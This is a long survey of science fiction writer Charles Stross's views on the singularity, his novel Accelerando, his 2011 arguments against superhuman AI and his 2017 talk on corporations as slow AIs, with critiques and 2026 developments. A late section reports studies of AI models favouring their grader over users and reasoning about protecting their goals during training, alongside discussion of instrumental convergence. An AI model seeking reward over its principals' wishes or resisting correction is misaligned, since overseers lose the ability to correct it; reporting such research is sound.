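# Charles Stross on the singularity, corporations as slow AIs, and technology billionaires

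## Stross, the extropians and Accelerando, to 2005

Charles Stross (born 1964) is a British science fiction writer who lives in Edinburgh. According to Locus' *Charles Stross* (2005), he qualified as a pharmacist in 1987, retrained in computer science, and worked as a technical author and programmer until 2000, when he began to write full time. He has since won three Hugo awards, among the best-known prizes in the field, and he gives his opinions on technology on his blog, Charlie's Diary. People concerned with AI know him mainly for *Accelerando* (2005), a novel about three generations of a family who live through a technological singularity, a supposed point at which machines smarter than people make change too fast for people to foresee or follow. The SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* ranks it as the fullest attempt yet in fiction to depict what such an event would do to human life.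 Stross came to reject the idea, and in 2011 he published his reasons for thinking a singularity unlikely.

### Vinge, Moravec and the extropians

Others developed the idea of the singularity before Stross wrote about it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave it its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there: computers that become intelligent on their own, large networks that become intelligent together with their users, interfaces so close that a person plus a machine counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes.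 Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats every person at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

Stross later relied on Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind running very fast, while strong superhumanity is a mind of a different quality, which extra speed alone may never produce. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live a thousand years as a dog, would arrive at any human insight.

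Writers on AI use "hard takeoff" for a rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it in days or months, and "slow takeoff" for one that takes years or decades. Vinge expected a fast takeoff, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but he also described how it might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the machines of the early 1990s could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap.

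The other idea the novel depends on is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer and running it there. Its best-known advocate was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined a robot surgeon that scans a brain layer by layer, simulates each layer in a computer, and removes the tissue once the simulation behaves the same way.

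Stross met people who took all this seriously on the extropians' mailing list. The extropians were a largely libertarian movement of the 1990s that promoted life extension, uploading and self-improving AI. In 2025 he told the news agency AFP that he remembered "some interesting and very odd people" there. In Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), a discussion on the WELL, an early online community, Stross called himself a "fellow-traveller" who found some of the extropians' methods dubious but had no quarrel with their goals and principles. Another participant had just enjoyed the parody of extropians in Stross's first published novel.

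### What Stross told the list in February 2001

On 26 February 2001 Stross sent the list a message he had written the day before for a science fiction newsgroup. The novelist Steve Stirling had there dismissed Vinge's idea as a version of the Rapture, the sudden ascent to heaven that some Christians expect, "with pseudoscience tacked on". Stirling said that real growth curves flatten into an S. In *Re: The non-existence of posthumans*, Stross (2001) agreed that many people who thought the singularity imminent resembled believers in the Rapture, and that single technologies level off. But he argued that each new technology helps to start others, and that if you stack enough S curves on top of each other, the result looks "awfully like an exponential".

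His positive case starts from the assumption that intelligence is a kind of computation. If it is, and people build a machine that thinks as well as a person, that machine can build another, and extra hardware will make it faster. This would be Vinge's weak superhumanity. Stross expected it to bring very rapid improvement in everything, including cheap fusion power if there is a shortcut to it, but he said a singularity also required higher orders of intelligence, different in kind from ours. If these exist, a fast AI trying to improve itself is more likely than human scientists to reach them, and people would then understand events about as well as the cat on his mouse mat understood his posting. He called this step "the big leap of faith". On whether higher orders of intelligence are possible, he answered, "Don't know -- we have no evidence."

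The early steps of Stross's argument are weaker than he made them sound. The sum of a fixed number of S curves eventually flattens, as each curve does. It keeps growing exponentially only if new curves start ever more often or climb ever higher. Stross's evidence that they would was the growing number of scientists, but that number is limited unless machines can do science too, which is what he was trying to show. He was also "certain" that a human-equivalent machine could invent another one, though no single human has ever invented one.

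Still, this is the message of a conditional believer, and he wasn't the only one on the list. In the same thread Max More, the philosopher who had founded the movement, called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic" and said he expected a swell of change where others expected a spike. Stross also thought Moravec was over-optimistic about how soon computers could match a brain. The nearest thing to uploading he could cite was an experiment in which researchers had wired electronic neurons to living ones from a spiny lobster's stomach ganglion and obtained realistic rhythms. He called it the first actual case of uploading, which is generous, because an electronic neuron that can match the rhythm of living ones is not a copy of a particular lobster's neuron.

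### Accelerando

"Lobsters" is the first of the nine stories that make up *Accelerando*. The publication history at the front of the book (Stross, 2005) puts it in the June 2001 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, and Locus and the SF Encyclopedia agree. Stross, posting as cstross on the programmers' forum Hacker News in May 2026, gave the year as 2002. That looks like a slip of memory, perhaps helped by a separate 2002 ebook edition that the SF Encyclopedia lists. In 2026 he also said he wrote the story in 1998, but in 2003, when the events were fresher, he said "1998 and early 1999". He must have revised it later, because the opening chapter of the book mentions Russia's "Putinesque puritanism" and Vladimir Putin became prime minister only in August 1999. Stross told Locus that he was halfway through a sequel when he had the "insane idea" of a trilogy of trilogies, which took him five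 years.

The first three stories follow Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away and lives on the gratitude of the people they enrich. Much of his thinking happens outside his head, in what Stross calls a metacortex. This "distributed cloud of software agents" borrows computing power from nearby machines, researches things for Manfred, and returns at night to share what it has found. Chapter 3 shows a danger of this arrangement when a mugger runs off with a victim's "stolen memories" and leaves him sitting on the cobbles, unable to work out what has happened to him. In chapter 1, Manfred takes a phone call from an AI that claims to belong to the KGB and wants to defect. Glenn's (2022) plot summary in *Hadron Age SF (42)* explains that the callers are really uploaded spiny lobsters that want to get away from people. Manfred finds them work as the crew of an automated space factory,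 which helps to set a legal precedent for the rights of AIs and uploaded minds.

His daughter Amber grows up with half her mind running on processors outside her skull. As a teenager she runs away to Jupiter and starts a self-expanding factory on its moons, which makes her a power in the outer solar system. An uploaded copy of her then leaves for a brown dwarf nearly three light years away to find the source of an alien signal. Her ship is a slab of computers the size of a Coke can, carrying a few dozen uploaded people, because accelerating human bodies to the speed needed for the trip would take far too much energy.

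While she is away, machines take the solar system apart, starting with Mercury. They turn its matter into a swarm of small computers that orbit the sun and run on sunlight, and Venus, Mars and the Moon follow. Stross tells this part in news bulletins between the scenes. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, collects these bulletins.

The bulletins use the solar system's computing power divided by its mass as a clock. The planets weigh about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms. In chapter 2, the 45,000 babies born each day add 10²³ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and the day's output of microchips adds the same amount. The figure for babies works out at roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ MIPS per brain, within the range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ that Stross had quoted to the extropians. The singularity comes some time after the clock passes one MIPS per gram, which for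 the whole system is about 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS, or the computing power of a trillion brains. Stross said in 2003 that he "stole" the clock from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He also complained to AFP that Kurzweil had "strip-mined" the extropians' conversations for his own books.

By chapter 7 capitalism has given way to Economics 2.0, a set of algorithms that allocate resources better than markets do. Nobody can fully take part in it without what Stross calls "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Human refugees live in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere, with free food, housing and monster trucks. They are richer than anyone in our time but very poor compared with their neighbours. The dominant minds of the inner system, the Vile Offspring, are less openly hostile to people than earlier generations of machines were, but they have a use for the Earth's matter.

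### Companies in the novel

Companies do much of the pushing aside of humans in Accelerando, though they begin as a joke. In chapter 1 the US government has broken up Microsoft, and the fragments have automated their legal departments. They create, float and swap subsidiaries so fast that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owes the money no longer exists, though the same staff still write the same software in the same Mumbai offices. In chapter 2 Manfred reflects that "increasingly automated corporations don't understand mortality", which handicaps them in dealing with "the humans they graze on". He owns a web of such firms, and his project in that chapter is to "set the companies free". He tells a lawyer who rings about one of them that its president, secretary and chair are three other companies, that those companies own all its shares, and that its regulations are written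 in Python, a programming language.

Four chapters later the joke has become serious. The immediate cause of humanity's fall from dominance is "an attack of self-aware corporations", a family of new species that arose from combining international business law with brain-like computing. In response, the survivors on Saturn have banned the formation of limited liability companies. A leaflet for new arrivals lists it with slavery among the few things their permissive society forbids, and adds the cross-reference "see: singularity".

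*Accelerando* already contains half of the idea behind Stross's 2017 talk, which called corporations old, slow AIs. The novel's companies acquire minds because software takes over running them, while the talk concerns ordinary firms staffed by humans. A remark Stross made to Locus in January 2005 is closer to the talk than anything in the plot. He complained of "a planetary government that's running on autopilot" through treaties and trade rules, with nobody in control and nobody to complain to.

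### Forecast or future shock

In an interview from the time of publication, quoted by Glenn, Stross took "an eventual mature nanotechnology as a given by the late 21st century". Nanotechnology here means machines that build things atom by atom. He also saw no serious practical obstacle to connecting brains directly to computers, and thought the two developments together would matter more than anything since the invention of farming.

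Twenty years later he gave AFP a different sort of account. He had been an overworked programmer at a start-up, "on the edge of a nervous breakdown", and was trying "to bottle up all the future shock". He had already described this period similarly in a memoir passage in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009), which says he spent most of two years under stress at Datacash, an online payments firm, and wrote fiction as "a therapeutic distraction".

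The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns what he expected and the other why he wrote. In 2003, before *Accelerando* came out, he wrote on the WELL, "I know damn well that I can't predict the future," adding that he could try to invent a plausible one. He thought the book was more rigorous than his space opera because it started closer to the present, and he predicted that it would be obsolete by the time he finished it.

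Stross's view changed, and readers also mistook the novel for a forecast. In 2005 he thought the book's main technologies were coming, but by 2011 he was arguing against the singularity that they lead to in the plot. The book, though, was a thought experiment from the start. Some of the confusion came from the press. Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* opened with a scene from the then-unpublished novel, in which a journalist asks the starship's crew whether they believe in the singularity, and then assured readers that this was "a very real term". Others read *Accelerando* simply as a novel. It won the Locus Award for best science fiction novel, and one reader's review, *Stross, Charles -- Accelerando*, praised Stross for not avoiding the singularity but found the ending unconvincing.

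### Two recent readings

The 2025 LessWrong post criticizes people who expect a slow takeoff for tending to picture only the early years, when events still make sense to humans, and offers *Accelerando* as a worked example of the rest. It applies the novel to defensive acceleration (d/acc), the hope that defensive technology and a balance between many powers can keep the world stable with no single AI in charge. The author thinks such a world is unlikely and that the novel is rosier than reality would be. Even so, the author considers the novel's outcome about as good as d/acc supporters can coherently hope for. The post also says that most of the gadgets in chapter 1 could "just barely" be built today.

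Stross denies that *Accelerando* is optimistic about technology or in favour of AI. By the end of the story, he wrote in the Hacker News discussion of May 2026 about the novel's AI agents, "our entire species is extinct", and all that remains of it is simulations or memories inside something that may not count as alive. In the same discussion, a commenter marvelled that he had written one passage in 2005. Stross corrected the date to 1998 and said that the direction of things "was obvious in the late 90s". Five months earlier, in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he had made the more modest claim that science fiction writers sometimes "hit the target by accident".

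Stross and the LessWrong author disagree less than they seem to, because the post's title means "reasonably nice" compared with worse takeoffs. They differ over who counts as a survivor. The leaflet on Saturn tells reconstructed dead people that their memories are fabrications and that "this is the first time you have ever been alive", which supports Stross. Yet in chapter 8 most people who still have bodies live on Earth, and the sensible ones are trying to leave before the Vile Offspring dismantle it. The bulletin in that chapter puts the human population at six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether copies and simulations count as people.

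## Three arguments against the singularity, 2011

In early 2009 Stross told readers of his blog, Charlie's Diary, not to wait for a singularity. *The 21st century* (Stross, 2009) is a list of questions and answers about the next hundred years, mostly on climate, cities and resources. Technoccult's *Charlie Stross’s The 21st century FAQ* (2009) quoted it on 4 March. His answers on the singularity and space colonization both begin "Forget it." He thought the singularity would probably pass 99.999% of humanity by, "unless we're very unlucky".

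Stross advised applying Pascal's Wager in reverse. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because they stand to gain everything if he does and lose little if he doesn't. Stross reasoned that if a singularity comes and takes an interest in us, "all our plans go out the window", and if it never comes, anyone who waited for AIs to hold back the sea will have wasted the time. He concluded that people should plan as though it won't happen. This reasoning works whatever the odds of a singularity are, but it fails if preparation can affect how a singularity turns out, as people who work on AI safety believe it can.

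Michael Anissimov, a singularitarian (someone who expects a singularity and treats it as something to plan for or bring about), attacked the FAQ, and he and Stross argued in the comments on Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009). Stross wrote that nobody can plan an engineering project around a material that isn't yet on the drawing board, and called himself agnostic about whether a singularity would be good for people. Anissimov replied that singularitarians weren't counting on rescue. He said many of them thought a successful singularity might well never occur, but worked for one because the cause was important.

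### What Stross claimed

Stross made his case more fully in "Three arguments against the singularity", an essay on Charlie's Diary. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) linked to it on 22 June. Stross wanted to correct readers of *Accelerando* who kept emailing him on the assumption that he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". He challenged three ideas popular among the extropians: superhuman AI, mind uploading and the simulation argument.

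Stross wrote that he couldn't prove that a hard takeoff won't happen, that uploading won't work or that we don't live in a simulation, because nobody had seriously attempted any of these things. He could only guess at the odds, which he thought were poor. A reader copied another of his remarks into the comments on Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*: "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." But he said he was tired of fans who demanded to know how soon they could upload.

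In his much bolder summary, he says we will see no hard takeoff, no slow takeoff, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind. This helps explain why some critics took him for an absolutist. Anissimov, as quoted in Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011), counted Stross among the very few non-religious thinkers who believe human-level AI is impossible, though Stross had said "unlikely". Stross closed with the same advice as in 2009, which was not to live on the assumption that any of this will arrive in your lifetime.

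### Why he thought human-equivalent AI unlikely

Stross starts from Vinge's route to superhuman AI, in which builders improve machines step by step and reach human-equivalent AI along the way. He argues that if human-equivalent AI is unlikely, the later steps are unlikely too.

Stross thought human-equivalent AI unlikely because human intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon of human physiology" that lasted only because it helped primates survive. Most of what helped primates is of no use in a machine that people buy to do work. They want software that understands speech and takes hints, without laziness, emotional instability, a need for sleep or "motivations of its own" that could lead a self-driving car to argue about where to go.

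Stross also saw an ethical obstacle. Shutting down a conscious program may be murder. Genetic algorithms breed many variants of a program and discard the worst, so using them to evolve conscious software may amount to genocide. He thought societies might restrict such work much as they restrict research on human embryos.

The trouble is that "equivalent" can mean either a machine that resembles a person, with drives, moods and a sense of self, or a machine that can do what a person can do. Stross gives decent reasons why nobody would build the first kind, but Vinge's route needs only the second. A program doesn't need human drives or moods to design better programs. Anissimov and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this reply at the time. According to a summary by IEET, a technology think tank, they argued that general intelligence need not arise or function the way ours did. Anissimov pointed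 out that engineers had built aircraft without copying birds.

Robin Hanson, the economist who writes Overcoming Bias, also doubted that an AI would rapidly improve itself into dominance, and Stross had linked to his post on the subject. Yet Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful believers in a singularity would agree that designers would try to make AI helpful and free of human failings. In his view, that tells us little about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether one group will capture the gains, or how much the economy will speed up, and he found no argument in the essay on these questions.

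Stross made a better argument in the comments under his essay. Evolution may have tuned the brain so closely to its job, as "the operating system for a shaved plains ape", that nobody can easily tweak it into something smarter. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to copy a brain and then improve the copy, but it doesn't apply to other designs for AI. In an email interview around the same time, he named the milestones that would make him expect human-level AI within five years. One was a good functional simulation of a human neuron, together with a working model of the brain and peripheral nervous system. The other was a household robot that could clean a toilet or put a new hem on a pair of jeans. Both fit his belief that intelligence is embodied, and neither involves mathematics or writing.

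### Schroeder's user-centred AI

To get round the ethical problem, Stross borrowed an idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder, which he also used in his own novel *Rule 34* (2011). The idea is that consciousness is a mechanism that models the internal states of a body. It normally models one's own body, but some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an external object, and others are convinced they are dead while they walk around. If the sense of self can shift in this way, designers could build an AI that centres it on the user. The AI would feel the user's needs as its own and have no competing self to look after.

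Stross thought such a machine might harm its user by accident, but would no more turn on its user deliberately than you would shoot yourself in the head. He also thought it would no more try to make itself superintelligent than your right hand would "grow a motorcycle" and ride off. He therefore forecast increasingly attentive machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

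The comparison with suicide is a poor guarantee, since people do kill themselves. The comparison with the hand has a deeper problem. As one reader pointed out at the time, an AI doesn't have to care about itself to value becoming smarter. A perfectly devoted assistant that can serve its user better with more computing power has a reason to get more. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals will seek the same means, such as money, resources or survival. A hand has no such reasons because it doesn't plan, but an assistant good enough to anticipate its user's needs would have to plan.

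Schroeder's position was more radical than Stross's use of it. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, a guest post for Charlie's Diary that August, Schroeder (2011) argued that mind is always embodied, that physical form ultimately determines values, and that values matter more than intelligence in driving change. He complained that the singularity, once a startling scenario, had become the future everybody assumes. He offered his alternative as a second set of assumptions to plan with and said it might be wrong.

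### Who would want to build one?

Much of Stross's case depends on what buyers want. A commenter under the essay, signing as Simon, claimed to know half a dozen people who would build a self-directed AI tomorrow "and damn the consequences", and to be one of them. Simon thought that if such a machine is possible, somebody will eventually build it. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, quotes Anissimov as saying that he and his allies wanted AIs that try to bootstrap themselves to a higher level, and that if one country shut them down they would go to another. Simon and Anissimov were right that a majority of customers can't stop a minority from building such an AI, though the minority would need money, possibly a great deal of it.

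Ramez Naam, a novelist who also taught at Singularity University, argued that digital minds wouldn't attract funding. He first made the case in a guest post on Charlie's Diary in about February 2014. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he accepted that digital minds were possible but saw no reason for a company to pay for one. A sentient search engine would earn Google nothing extra, and the research might take decades, with no limit on the cost. Customers would want an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, and would prefer one that was "all artifice". Investors and universities would also avoid the question of whether they could switch a digital mind off.

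Naam's own examples undermine this. He noted that people once expected any machine that played chess, proved theorems or recognized speech to be sentient, and that none of these tasks turned out to require sentience. A lack of demand for sentient machines therefore doesn't limit ability, and companies can pursue one useful skill after another and end up with a machine that outperforms people.

He had a separate argument against a hard takeoff. Suppose that the work needed to design an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, and that a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can do twice the design work in the same time, but its successor will be only √2 times as intelligent, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is the square root of that ratio, about 19%, and later gains keep shrinking. The combined gain approaches 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, so the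 successors never exceed twice the first AI's intelligence. The process runs away only if the work rises roughly in proportion to intelligence.

Naam based the square rule on an analogy with simulating molecules, where the fastest approximate methods follow the same rule. He had no measurement of how hard it is to design minds. His calculation also assumes fixed hardware and a fixed number of copies, though a company can run thousands of copies of a working AI and buy more chips every year. Even in his pessimistic case, the machine ends up four times as intelligent as the team that made it, which many people would call a singularity. His example of Intel is more persuasive, because Intel used its own chips to design better ones for decades and got steady doublings with no sudden leap.

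Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagreed with Naam about the timing but compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. Estimating when the singularity will happen in this way can give almost any date, depending on the guesses used.

### Uploading and the simulation argument

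Stross allowed that uploading is "not obviously impossible" to anyone who doesn't think the mind is separate from the body, but he expected it to cause a religious war. In the comments he said it would force believers to choose between two conclusions, and he thought they would fight both. Either there is an immortal soul, and the copy in the computer lacks one or has trapped one, or there isn't, and the dead people they love are gone.

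Several Christians in the comments were not persuaded. One wrote that the soul either goes into the machine with the personality or doesn't, and that theologians could argue about it for a few centuries without the system breaking. Another pointed out that Christian thinkers had long discussed intelligent beings without souls. Even if Stross was right about the reaction, a religious conflict in some countries need not stop others from developing the technology.

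His second objection was that our minds need bodies. He cited the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, that people have an inborn attachment to other living things, and suspected that the hardest part of uploading would be the body and its surroundings. The molecular biologist Athena Andreadis agreed in an essay excerpted by Futurismic. Much of the brain handles signals from the body, and she argued that without them it could misjudge the world to the point of hallucination. But anyone able to simulate a brain could probably simulate a body too, though Stross was right that this is a large extra job.

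Simulating the brain alone is hard. Naam described an IBM simulation that had about as many neurons as a cat's brain and ran 600 times slower than a real one. It left out the receptors that drugs and neurotransmitters act on, and the glial cells, which help with thinking. The only scans detailed enough to map every connection required slicing up or burning away the brain. Naam still believed uploading would work eventually.

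To show how badly uploaded people might fare, Stross quoted a 1993 essay in which Moravec compared a human mind in cyberspace to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. The dolphins are artificial intelligences that have already surpassed humans. The passage is evidence against a comfortable digital afterlife, but it depends on the superhuman AI that Stross had just called unlikely.

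In his simulation argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations like ours survive to become vastly more advanced, almost no advanced civilizations run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Stross objected that nobody inside a simulation could test the idea, and suspected that beings capable of running one wouldn't bother with ancestors as primitive as us. Hanson replied that even if only a tiny fraction of our descendants ran simulations, there could be so many descendants that those running simulations would still outnumber the people who have really lived. This doesn't answer Stross's objection about testing, though an untestable idea can still be probable.

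Whether AI will surpass people has little to do with uploading or the simulation argument. It could happen even if uploading never works, and as easily inside a simulation as outside one. Stross included both topics because they were part of the same set of hopes among extropians. Uploading offered them immortality, and the simulation argument offered what he called a "deity-free afterlife". He complained that none of this helps anyone build a good life now.

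### The AI argument in 2026

Stross argued that human-equivalent AI is unlikely because human intelligence depends on human physiology, and this claim has fared badly. In August 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was a question about quantum games that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that this batch "hits home" in a way earlier ones had not.

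Two months later, Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) described a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's AI. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast method can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

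Today's chatbots and agents rest on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, and building them did not require reproducing a primate. One could say in Stross's defence that evolution did contribute, because people with bodies wrote the text. But it contributed only through that text, and the models have no sleep or hormones. A proof does not show that a machine equals people at everything, and proofs have the advantage that software can check them. Whether these systems are human-equivalent across the board is still open to argument, but Stross's reason for doubting that they could be has failed.

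His claim about demand was half right. Customers did want helpful machines. OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and most of what an assistant does for them fits the image of the serving hand. But customers also wanted machines that need less supervision. Companies now sell agents that pursue a goal through many steps and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Naam's prediction that weak incentives would leave strong AI largely unfunded was wrong, because the pursuit of useful software led to it. The ethical barrier hasn't stopped the work either, but it hasn't been clearly tested, since nobody has established that any of these systems is conscious.

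Evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed, even within one company. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counted four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and added that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying the loop runs by itself.

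Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI's help may be keeping the rate of progress steady, as faster chips did at Intel. That would be self-improvement without a hard takeoff. It wouldn't prove Stross right to flatly deny any exponential outburst, because steady growth on an index can be exponential growth in what the index measures, and a loop that still needs people today may need them less next year.

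His assumption that designers could simply leave motives out was natural in 2011, but it now looks the weakest of all. Developers now train their models, and training can instil tendencies that nobody intended. In "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs" (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. The experiment covered one run of one model and doesn't show that the finished products people use behave this way.

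"GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior" (Apollo Research, October 2026) is harder to interpret. Apollo found that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. This resembles Schroeder's machine, which takes other people's needs as its own, but here adopting other people's goals gave the model a reason to resist change. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

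## Corporations as old, slow AIs, 2017

In June 2011 Stross thought that hardly anyone would want an AI with motives of its own, but six months earlier he had argued that companies were non-human entities with their own goals and already dominated the world. He made the argument in "Invaders from Mars", posted on Charlie's Diary on 10 December 2010, as an "admittedly whimsical" explanation of why voters feel powerless. The post, as reprinted on the blog page *Corperate Sociopathy and Utopia* (2010), describes companies as "hive organisms" whose workers put aside their own goals in favour of growth, profit and the avoidance of pain, meaning lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price.

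Stross also recounted in the post how American courts began to treat companies as persons in the 19th century and how the United States spread its corporate model abroad after 1945. Companies then lobbied trade negotiators, and the resulting treaties limited what national politicians could do about their economies. Stross's example was Ireland, which had just passed a brutal austerity budget but left corporation tax alone for fear that multinationals would leave. He concluded that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

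Boudreaux (2010), in *Open Letter to Charlie Stross*, replied that the description fits governments much better, since he can refuse to buy from a company but must obey the state. This is true of a single purchase, but Stross was complaining about laws and treaties, which still apply to customers who shop elsewhere.

The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Futurismic (2010), made a stronger objection. He said greedy individuals had caused the financial crisis, using companies to enrich themselves and often bringing those companies down. A hive organism intent on its own survival shouldn't let its managers do that.

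In *Marx’s Theory of Alien Nation*, Frase (2010) liked the argument but thought it was really about capitalism, which Marx had described in similar terms. Frase added that because people made these aliens themselves, a robot takeover was the proper science fiction image.

### The company as an artificial person

Seven years later Stross chose an image close to Frase's. In December 2017 he gave the keynote, *Dude, you broke the future!*, at the 34th Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He began by setting aside the singularity, which he now called a Christian heresy in disguise. He saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI. He said people were getting self-optimizing tools that are no more like our intelligence than "a Boeing 737 is like a seagull". Anissimov had used nearly the same comparison against him in 2011.

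Stross then told the audience that artificial intelligence had arrived between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". He quoted Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the 1790s. Kyd defined a corporation as many individuals united in one body, with "perpetual succession under an artificial form", which the law allows to act in several respects as an individual. It can own property, take on obligations, sue and be sued. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 set up a register where anyone could create such a legal person for a fee. Later laws limited what shareholders could lose if the business failed.

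In Stross's account, a company is artificial, pursues goals, and replaces its people much as a body replaces its cells. It also has a life cycle. Stross said that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s but less than 20 by 2017. Companies can leave the index by shrinking or merging, so this isn't quite a lifespan. He argued that even chief executives are replaceable, citing the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had dismissed him two months earlier. The company went bankrupt the following March.

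In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a talk subtitled "Threat or Menace?" that he gave on 13 December 2019 at the University of Edinburgh's *IT Futures* (2019) conference, Stross returned to the question of what does the thinking in a company. A Boeing 787 has about six million parts, and no single engineer could design one. Stross compared Boeing to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. He concluded that Boeing has no mind as such, but works like a rule-based AI and shows the drives of a living thing. His claim is about how companies behave, so it doesn't require them to be conscious. The comparison with Searle's room is loose, because the person in the room doesn't understand the questions or the answers, while Boeing's engineers know what an aeroplane is for and can object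 to a bad one.

### Paperclips and revenue

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it keeps finding better ways to turn metal into paperclips until it has used up the metal in the solar system. It has no malice toward the people who built it, but its goal takes no account of what happens to them. Stross said that Elon Musk was obsessed with this danger and hadn't noticed that his own companies resembled it. He described Tesla as a battery maximizer, SpaceX as a maximizer of payloads in orbit, and SolarCity as a maximizer of solar panels.

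He linked these firms through instrumental convergence, which a reader had used in 2011 to challenge his picture of an AI with no ambitions. A brewer and a life insurer both need revenue, because without it a company goes bust or a bigger one buys it. He said that making money is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals. They usually make it through their stated business, but sometimes they try to change the rules so that money comes to them regardless.

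These are two different claims. If revenue is only a means, a brewer needs only enough to keep brewing. If the final goal is the return to shareholders, which is how Stross described Musk's firms, no amount is enough and the company is much closer to a paperclip maximizer. Real companies vary between these extremes. Stross allowed for some of this variety when he said that existing AIs, unlike the imagined one, have several agendas: their stated goal, profit, expansion, and the wishes of "whoever is currently in the driver's seat". By including those wishes, he conceded a good deal to Krugman. They also mean that a company can sacrifice some profit for another aim, which a paperclip maximizer never would.

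### The car industry

Stross's longest example is the car. Mass motoring needs petrol stations and pipelines, which need access to oil. He traced the occupation of Iraq and Western support for the Saudi monarchy to that need, but gave little argument for the connection. Mass motoring also needs roads, laws against jaywalking, and towns built to suit drivers, which puts buses and trams at a disadvantage. Companies pay lobbyists to get such laws, and sometimes they bribe officials. Stross pointed to Ernest Marples, the British transport minister in the 1960s, who oversaw the closure of many branch railways and made a fortune from shares in a motorway builder.

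Stross said that car makers and the oil, road-building and insurance industries together form a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem", though no car maker is a pure paperclip maximizer on its own. He said this ecosystem kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. That figure was sound, since the World Health Organization's *Global status report on road safety 2023* put road deaths in 2021 at about 1.19 million. His comparison with the First World War was too strong, because that war killed more than two million soldiers a year.

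Including insurers weakens the example, because they lose money on crashes. American car insurers fund crash tests that push manufacturers to build safer cars. An ecosystem whose members have conflicting goals is a poor match for a machine with one goal, and such conflicts give people one way to restrain companies.

Stross also credited regulation with making cars safer. In the 1930s, indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional, and in the 1950s seat belts weren't standard. He said regulators are the tool that political systems use to stop paperclip maximizers from running amok.

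### Why regulation fails, and the web

Stross worried that regulation often fails through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. A regulator of complex technology has to hire people who understand it, and most of those people come from the industry. Ajit Pai, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it voted to abolish its net neutrality rules that month, had been a lawyer at the telecoms company Verizon.

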